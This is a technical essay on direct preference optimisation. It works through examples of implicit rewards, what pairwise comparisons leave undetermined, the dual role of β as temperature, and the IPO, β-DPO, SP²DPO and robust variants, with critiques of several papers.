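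For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ be the chance that $y_1$ wins, and let $d = s_1 - s_2$ be the difference between their scores. The average loss over many noisy judgements of this pair is the same expression that matched InfoNCA's loss for two responses. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means $d = r_1 - r_2$. Setting $s = r + C(x)$ achieves this for every pair at once, so the best score is the reward itself, up to the term $C(x)$.

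The argument doesn't depend on which distribution produced the responses. They could come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, another model or two different models, as long as the judge's choice depends only on the texts and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Sampling affects how often each comparison occurs, but every comparison has the same target. With independent positives and negatives, however, changing the distribution of the negatives changes the target.

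### An example with three responses

It's tempting to treat winners as samples from $p_+$, losers as samples from $p_-$, and to conclude that DPO estimates the log-ratio of the two. This would be a different quantity from the reward. Let $q(y)$ be the distribution that both responses come from, and let

$$w(y) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

be the average win rate of $y$ against a random opponent. A response can win as the first draw or as the second, so its share among all winners is $2q(y)w(y)$. Its share among all losers is $2q(y)(1-w(y))$. The factor $2q(y)$ cancels in the ratio, and the log density ratio is $\log\frac{w(y)}{1-w(y)}$, the log-odds of the average win rate.

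Take three equally likely responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The two draws are independent, so a response sometimes meets a copy of itself, and then it wins half the time. The response with reward 3 beats the others with probabilities $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ and $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so its average win rate is $(0.953 + 0.881 + 0.5)/3 = 0.778$. The same calculation for the others gives this table:

| Reward | Average win rate | Share of winners | Share of losers | Log density ratio |
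|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.272 | 0.181 | 0.485 | −0.984 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.367 | −0.200 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.519 | 0.148 | 1.253 |

The log density ratios span 2.24, while the rewards span 3. Adding a constant to the ratios can't make them equal the rewards, because it shifts all three values equally and leaves their span unchanged.

Which score is right depends on how the developer pairs winners with losers. If the developer keeps each winner with the loser it beat, the best score has gaps of 1 and 2. If the developer shuffles the losers, pairing each winner with a loser from another comparison on the same prompt, the winners and losers become independent and the best gaps are 0.78 and 1.45. The shuffle doesn't change which responses are winners or losers, or the loss formula, but it does change the trained policy. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best response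 has a probability of 84% with the original pairs and 75% with the shuffled pairs.

The log density ratio also depends on how often each response is drawn as an opponent. If the response with reward 0 accounts for 80% of the draws and the others for 10% each, the ratio's span grows from 2.24 to 2.47, although no reward has changed.

The compression is general. Hold the opponents fixed and raise one response's reward. The log-odds of its average win rate then rise at the rate

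$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_j(1-\sigma_j)]}{w(1-w)}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is its chance of beating opponent $j$, and $w$ is the average of the $\sigma_j$. The numerator equals $w - \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]$. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the numerator is at most $w - w^2$ and the rate is at most 1. It equals 1 only if all opponents have the same reward. The density ratio of winners to losers therefore ranks responses in the right order, but it understates the gaps between them. Someone who only wants a ranking can ignore the distinction. It matters to anyone who wants the RLHF policy, because the size of the gaps determines how far the policy should move.

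### What the comparisons leave open

Implicit rewards are not comparable between answers to different prompts, because the constant $C(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and an answer to another has 1, the first answer is not necessarily better.

If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain of other responses, the constant in DPO has to be $C(x) = -\beta\log Z(x)$, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. But real datasets compare very few responses, often just two per prompt.

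Take responses A, B and C from the first worked example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B. The loss is lowest when $h(\mathrm{B}) - h(\mathrm{A}) = 1$. The RLHF solution at $\beta = 1$ satisfies this, but so does a policy with $h(\mathrm{A}) = -3$ and $h(\mathrm{B}) = -2$. That policy gives A a probability of 3.0% and B 4.1%. The remaining 93% goes to C, which no judge has seen and which has a probability of 34% under the RLHF solution. The policy's implicit reward for C is 4.2 higher than for B, although the true gap is 1.

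The DPO loss is the same for these two policies. The second is an extreme case of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability. NCA, a variant of InfoNCA by the same team, has an optimum with a fixed constant. In a real language model, the starting weights, the architecture and the length of training determine which of the equally good solutions emerges. The population result, that the best score is the reward, does not cover responses outside the comparisons.

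### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The results so far also assume that some setting of the model's parameters produces the right implicit reward. This need not be true, because a language model has far more possible responses than parameters. Gopalan and colleagues asked what DPO does when this assumption is false.

DPO minimises a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, weighted by the number of times that pair was compared. Each divergence is between the true win probabilities and those that the implicit reward predicts. If the policy can represent the true reward, every divergence can be zero at once, so the weights don't matter and DPO finds the RLHF policy. If the policy can't represent the true reward, some errors remain, and the weights determine how they are distributed across the pairs.

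In the example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. The reference policy is uniform, with $\theta = 0$. The policy can make the second-best response more likely than the worst only by increasing $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely.

Suppose most of the data compare the middling response with the worst. DPO fits that comparison and increases $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large $\beta$, but the differences between implicit rewards are exactly linear in $\theta$ here, so we can also work out the case $\beta = 1$:

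| Training | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all data compare middling with worst | 1.00 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all data compare best with middling | −0.50 | 51% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 66% | 2.42 |

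In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than before training, even though the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss. RLHF with the same one-parameter policy and a correct reward model would have improved the policy, because a separate reward model can represent the rewards even when the policy can't.

This is an existence proof with one parameter and lopsided data, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in large models. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from AuxDPO, a modified method that adds two adjustable numbers to the loss for every training pair. A penalty steers these numbers towards the parts of the reward that would not change the RLHF solution for small updates. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with each method and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice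 test covering many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. The comparison doesn't show whether AuxDPO's large gain comes from fixing the problem or from the extra variables absorbing noisy labels.

### A lower loss with the rejected response still ahead

Even a perfectly flexible policy with a correct implicit reward may not be more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) centres its criticism of DPO on this point.

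Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy favours the preferred response, and write $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for its value under the reference policy. From the RLHF solution it follows that

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative enough, the rejected response remains more likely under $\pi^*$ despite its lower reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, so that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3.0$. With a reward gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward term is 2 and $\delta_{\pi^*} = -1.0$. The rejected response goes from 20 times as likely as the preferred one to 2.7 times as likely. The DPO loss on this pair still falls from 0.693 to 0.598, because it measures improvement over the reference policy.

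Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta$ for every pair in the data. The "only if" is wrong, because in the example the RLHF solution also favours the rejected response, so DPO and RLHF agree. They acknowledge in an appendix that DPO can validly substitute the policy for the reward whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$.

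The proof of the "only if" part starts at the RLHF solution, shifts some probability from $y_l$ to $y_w$, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But that loss includes only the comparisons $y_w$ won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that $y_l$ wins 45% of repeated comparisons. When the loss includes those comparisons too, its derivative $\sigma(d) - p$ is zero at the RLHF solution, which is therefore the minimum. If $y_l$ never wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, whether or not the reference policy ranks the pair correctly. So whether the RLHF solution minimizes the DPO loss depends on whether the labels are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, not on the condition on $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

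That noise is a practical problem because most datasets record only one judgement per pair. On such data, a flexible enough policy can always lower the loss by widening the margin. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Fisch and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude for a similar reason.

In their measurements, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback violated the condition. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69, so a violation almost always means that the reference policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower values, and the 45.5% probably reflects length as well as quality.

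The reward gaps also look suspiciously small. An average reward term of 0.20 at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a gap of 0.02. With a gap that small, Bradley–Terry judges would pick the preferred response 50.5% of the time. If the true gaps are nearer 1, the reward term is about 10 and fewer pairs violate the condition.

Yang and colleagues also argue that training can stall while the rejected response is still more likely, because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. How serious this is depends on how much more likely the rejected response is under the reference. In the example above, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two responses are equally likely. For a pair with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -47$, one standard deviation below zero, it would fall to 0.009.

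To test the effect of a bad reference policy, they fine-tuned one on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to user requests, were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively. CPO, their own method, subtracts an extra margin inside the sigmoid and reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. DPO evidently performs worse than CPO when the reference policy is bad. The experiment didn't include RLHF, so it can't show that RLHF would have performed better than DPO.

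### Implicit rewards on unseen responses

The remaining empirical question is how often $\beta h$ from a DPO-trained policy ranks new responses correctly, and whether an ordinary reward model does better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on test pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

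A year later, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause. Its explicit reward model computes a score with a linear function of the hidden vector the network produces after reading the prompt and the whole response, while its implicit one uses the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, the data and the loss.

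Razin and colleagues' most revealing test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit reward models had learned something that reversed the ranking.

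This happens because the probabilities of all possible first words must sum to one. If "Yes, I agree" is the preferred response, DPO makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, and the extra probability has to come from other words. "Sure" is one of the most likely alternatives, so a paraphrase that begins with "Sure" loses implicit reward. An explicit reward model doesn't have this constraint. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden vectors, so raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

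Razin and colleagues derive this from the gradient updates for a simplified case in which training leaves the hidden vectors unchanged. They prove that if all responses are also one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50% throughout training. In their experiments, they trained all the parameters on longer responses, and the effect remained.

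On realistic data the picture is more mixed. The next table gives the average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
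| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap is largest in the fifth row, where the implicit reward falls almost to chance on a dataset that differs mainly in its surface form. But in the third row the implicit reward is ahead by 10 points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording, but they do not always generalise worse. Whether the sensitivity hurts depends on what changes between training and use.

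An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%, yet the same model failed to generate a single valid route. This is evidence against a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The model can score routes correctly without generating them because its reward depends on a log-ratio, which can be high even for a very unlikely response. If a response's probability rises from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-36}$, its log-ratio is 9.2, which is a very high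 score, but the policy will almost never write it.

The difference in accuracy carries over to policies trained with these rewards. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They generated new responses with the model, labelled them with one of the two rewards, ran DPO again, and repeated the cycle once. The win rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit reward model.

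## Is β a temperature or an inverse temperature?

Both names are right, because DPO uses $\beta$ in two formulas and it does opposite jobs in them. In the loss, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratio:

$$\frac{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)}}{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)} + e^{\beta h(x,y_l)}}$$

This is the place of $1/\tau$ in InfoNCE, so here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and a larger $\beta$ makes the softmax sharper. In the solution of the RLHF objective, $\beta$ divides the reward:

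$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In DPO, $\beta$ is a temperature, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by $\beta$, while the loss multiplies the log-ratio of the policy to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\beta$. These are consistent because the optimal log-ratio is $r/\beta$ plus a constant, so multiplying it by $\beta$ gives back the reward, up to a constant.

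Hong and colleagues use the first meaning and call $\beta$ the "reverse temperature". Their paper defines the reward in two ways. The main text defines it as $\beta h + \beta\log Z(x)$, while the appendix on InfoNCE redefines it as the log-ratio alone, so $\beta$ enters once and the result is correct. The main text's reward already includes $\beta$, so it needs a temperature of 1. Putting it into the appendix's formula would give $\beta^2 h$, and with their training value of $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient on the log-ratio would be 0.01 instead of 0.1.

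Other papers add to the confusion. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, call $\beta$ a temperature even in the loss, where it multiplies the log-ratio. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) calls $\beta$ an "inverse temperature" and gives the KL penalty the coefficient $1/\beta$, so its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of DPO's. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write $\tau$ for DPO's $\beta$, so their $\tau$ is the reciprocal of the one in InfoNCE. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using two letters, $\alpha$ for the number that divides the reward and $\beta$ for the number that multiplies the log-ratio. In their notation, the policy that DPO trains matches the RLHF solution when the implicit reward equals the true reward and $\beta = \alpha$.

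### An example with 80% agreement

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and $\beta$ plays no part in that step. It matters when the reward becomes a policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\mathrm{A}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\mathrm{B}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{A}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{B}\mid x)} \times e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{A}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{B}\mid x)} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

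| $\beta$ | Gap in log-ratios | Factor on the odds of A over B | Share of A, if the reference is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 13.86 | $4^{10} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$ | 99.9999% |

If a policy starts out equally likely to write A or B, training with $\beta = 1$ makes it write A as often as annotators choose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a four-to-one majority for A among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one in the policy.

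The average DPO loss at the optimum is 0.500 nats in all three rows, because $\beta$ times the gap is always $\ln 4$. A small $\beta$ flattens the softmax in the loss, so the log-ratios have to move further apart to reach the same 80%. The loss therefore does not indicate how far the policy has moved from the reference.

### What β does to the gradient

Write $\Delta = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$ for the margin between the two log-ratios, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule adds a factor of $\beta$. The reference policy is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient:

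$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

So $\beta$ appears twice, once as an overall scale and once inside the weight that depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair. The product of the two factors looks like this:

| Margin $\Delta$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
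| −10 (ranked incorrectly) | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| +10 (ranked correctly) | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

A pair that is wrong by 10 nats gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair that is right by 10 nats when $\beta = 0.1$, and 22,000 times the weight when $\beta = 1$. The ratio for margins of $-m$ and $+m$ is $e^{\beta m}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weights become equal and training simply widens every margin. The overall scale of the weights often matters less than the table suggests, because optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

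In DPO, $\beta$ changes the margin at which the gradient is zero. In the 80% example, the average gradient over the annotators is zero at a margin of 1.39 when $\beta = 1$ and at 13.86 when $\beta = 0.1$. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, incorrectly claim that $\beta$ only rescales the gradient and does not shift these stationary points. They divide out the $\beta$ in front, but another remains inside the sigmoid. The choice of $\beta$ also mattered in their own sensitivity test, where they trained Mistral-7B with DPO at several values and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers are graded by a language model. Only $\beta = 0.01$ did relatively well, and some other values left the model worse than before preference training.

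With several rejected responses, $\beta$ also decides how the downward push is divided among them. The share of rejected response $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta h(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta h(x,y_k)}}$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ rejected responses. For log-ratios of 0, −1 and −2, the shares are 37%, 33% and 30% at $\beta = 0.1$. They are 67%, 24% and 9% at $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 5$ the first response takes 99%. A high $\beta$ thus concentrates training on the highest-scoring negatives, which researchers in contrastive learning call hard negatives.

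The score here is the log-ratio, which measures how much training has raised a response's probability, not how good or plausible the response is. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so all the rejected responses, including the obviously bad ones, have equal shares at any $\beta$. In contrastive learning, however, similarities between embeddings differ from the first step.

### Why τ = 0.07 and β = 0.1 are on different scales

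Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the same weights for image embeddings. They proved that the weight over the negatives becomes strictly more concentrated as $\tau$ falls, unless all the similarities are equal. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and only if it is more similar to the anchor image than the positive is. A network trained with the loss at that limit learned nothing useful. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, all negatives count equally.

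Wang and Liu compared temperatures by training networks without labels, freezing them, and fitting a linear classifier to the features. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 51.8% at $\tau = 0.07$, 56.4% at 0.3, 51.0% at 0.7 and 48.3% at 1.0. The infinite-temperature version reached 39.3%. When they gave that version only the nearest 4,095 images as negatives, its accuracy rose to 55.7%, so most of the benefit of a moderate temperature comes from the emphasis on hard negatives.

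Too much emphasis on the nearest negatives hurts because they are often images of the same class as the anchor. At $\tau = 0.07$, the loss pushes two images of the same class apart almost as if they were unrelated. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposes an adaptive $\tau$ because a fixed value can't both spread the features out and tolerate such false negatives. In preference data with several negatives, a rejected response that is nearly as good as the preferred one is similar to a false negative.

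The two temperatures can't be compared directly, because a temperature's effect depends on the spread of the scores it divides. A $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to $\tau = 10$, about 140 times the 0.07 in the image experiments, but the DPO softmax is not necessarily flatter. Wang and Liu's scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. At $\tau = 0.07$, a similarity gap of 0.1 becomes a scaled gap of 1.43, which favours one candidate by about 4 to 1. DPO's scores are sums over tokens and have no upper limit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same odds need a log-ratio gap of 14.3 nats. In a 200-token response, that is a change of only 0.07 nats per token, or about 7% in each token's probability.

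For the same reason, $\beta = 0.1$ has a different effect on short and long responses. A change of 0.07 nats per token adds up to 1.4 nats over 20 tokens and 140 nats over 2,000. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, so it uses much larger values of $\beta$. Liao and colleagues used 2.0 in one test, which for a 200-token response equals a coefficient of 0.01 on the summed log-probability.

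### When the labels have no noise

The 80% example has a finite optimum because 20% of the annotators disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that $\beta$ stops limiting the policy's drift when nobody disagrees. If A always beats B, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is infinite, and dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, however large the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is.

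True unanimity may be rare, but datasets with few judgements per pair make it look common. If the true preference for A is 80% and three annotators judge the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. With one judgement per pair, as is usual, every pair looks unanimous.

In practice, training stops before the margin becomes infinite, so $\beta$ still matters. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01 nats, the margin has to reach 46 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 4.6 at $\beta = 1$. $\beta$ and early stopping together limit the drift. The argument also treats each pair separately, but a network shares its parameters across all pairs, so opposite judgements about similar responses can limit the margins even if no exact pair appears twice.

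RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels and gives finite rewards. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy during the reinforcement-learning stage. DPO has no reinforcement-learning stage, so it loses that protection.

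Their remedy starts from a general objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. Choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, recovers RLHF and DPO under the Bradley–Terry model. This choice causes trouble because the log-odds rise steeply as the preference probability nears 1. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds only 1.4.

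Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues choose $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, and call the method IPO, for identity. The "reward" of a response is now its average win rate $w(y)$ against opponents from $\mu$. The solution has the familiar form, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{w/\beta}$, and for any two responses it implies

$$h(x,y) - h(x,y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed $1/\beta$. This restores the bound that DPO lacks.

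One could train a policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. The average win rates are unknown, but a proposition in the paper shows that they aren't needed. If $I$ is 1 when the judge prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, minimising the average of $\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y') - I/\beta\big)^2$ gives the same policy. The two targets differ on individual pairs, but the differences cancel in the average because $y$ and $y'$ are drawn independently from the same distribution.

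Each recorded pair can enter this loss in both orders, once with a target of $1/\beta$ and once with a target of 0. Adding the two squares and dropping the constant leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5 nats, and the loss penalises a margin of 8 as much as a margin of 2. We can compare the optimal margins of the two losses for a dataset with only two responses:

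| Annotators who prefer A | DPO margin, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO margin, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

At 80% agreement, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 20, while DPO multiplies them by a million. The same $\beta$ is therefore far more conservative in IPO than in DPO, so comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ is unfair.

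The remedy has drawbacks. IPO's squared loss is not a softmax cross-entropy, so the identity with InfoNCE does not extend to it. The optimum also depends on $\mu$, because a response's average win rate depends on its opponents, whereas the response's Bradley–Terry reward does not. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses IPO because of this dependence, to study how the choice of $\mu$ changes the policy.

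A bounded margin also does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because, as with DPO, the two log-ratios can rise or fall together and nothing directly constrains the policy on other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO lost accuracy on common sense and mathematics tests after training on Anthropic's dialogues, which have little to do with either subject. The paper's own method, which explicitly penalizes moving away from the reference policy, kept its performance.

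### Changing β during training or between pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *β-DPO* that the best $\beta$ depends on the data. They trained Pythia models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues, where the two responses are often close in quality. They also built a dataset with wider gaps by keeping the preferred responses and replacing each rejected one with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia model. On the close pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%, with GPT-4 judging its answers against the dataset's preferred ones. On the wide-gap pairs, a higher $\beta$ tended to help.

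They attribute the second result to overfitting. The way they built the wide-gap data suggests a more specific reason. No judge compared the new pairs, so the optimal score is the density ratio between the dataset's preferred responses and Pythia's output. A low $\beta$ then amplifies every difference between the two sources, including those unrelated to quality.

The method adjusts $\beta$ for each training batch:

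$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin in implicit reward, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to InfoNCA's) lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above average gets $\beta = 0.12$. A filter also reduces the influence of pairs with unusual margins. Wu and colleagues chose batches because a separate $\beta$ for each pair can make training unstable, and report improvements of more than 10% for models of all three sizes.

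He and colleagues set a separate $\beta$ for each pair and fix it before training. Three language models rate, from 0 to 1, how much the two responses differ and how confident they are that the label is right. $\beta$ increases linearly from 0.03 to 0.3 with the product of the two ratings, so a difference of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 give $\beta = 0.224$. He and colleagues prove that this is not the same as weighting the losses, because $\beta$ changes how quickly a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, and a fixed weight can't do that.

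Both methods raise $\beta$ when the gap is large, but Wu and colleagues do it to make the updates more cautious, and He and colleagues to make them stronger. Each is right about a different stage of training. At a margin of zero, the gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a pair with $\beta = 0.3$ has ten times the gradient of one with $\beta = 0.03$. By our calculation, the pair with the smaller $\beta$ has the larger gradient once the margin passes about 10.4 nats. At the optimum for noisy labels, the margin is the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so the pair with the smaller $\beta$ ends up further from the reference. He and colleagues write that smaller values anchor the policy more tightly, which can hold for a short run but not at convergence.

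Their tests used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and four small models. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before training | Random $\beta$ per pair | DPO, best of three $\beta$ | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | – | 32.6% | – | 31.2% |
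| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The ratings seem to carry some information, since the default version beats random values on all three models tested with both. But it doesn't beat ordinary DPO with a tuned $\beta$ on any of them. The "best version" column takes the highest score among many combinations of raters and prompts on the same benchmark, so its gains of 0.1 and 1.1 points could be luck. In practice, developers can skip the search over $\beta$, but they need the ratings instead.

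### Temperature as a robustness setting

There is another way to read the temperature, which comes from distributionally robust optimisation. In this approach, an imaginary adversary shifts the training distribution to make the loss worse, and the model learns to do well even then. A standard identity shows how this applies to a softmax over $n$ negatives with scores $s_i$:

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i/\tau}\right) = \max_Q\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{i\sim Q}[s_i] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\text{uniform})\Big\}$$

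The adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ over the negatives to maximize their expected score minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from uniform, measured in nats. The best choice is $Q_i \propto e^{s_i/\tau}$, which is the hard-negative weighting from before. A low temperature makes the adversary more powerful because it reduces the penalty for concentrating on high-scoring negatives. Ordinary DPO has only one rejected response, which leaves only one possible $Q$, so a robust version needs an adversary that acts on something else.

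*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applies the robust approach to DPO by adding one line of code to the loss. It reports better sentiment control in generated text and better single-turn dialogue, with both clean and noisy data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a different risk, that a model's users have different preferences from the people who labelled its data. Its adversary changes the preferences themselves, within a limited distance of those in the training set. $\beta$ alone cannot guard against either kind of shift, because a single coefficient scales the log-ratio in the same way for a mislabelled pair as for a pair on which people really disagree.

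## How much mutual information can the loss bound, and between what?

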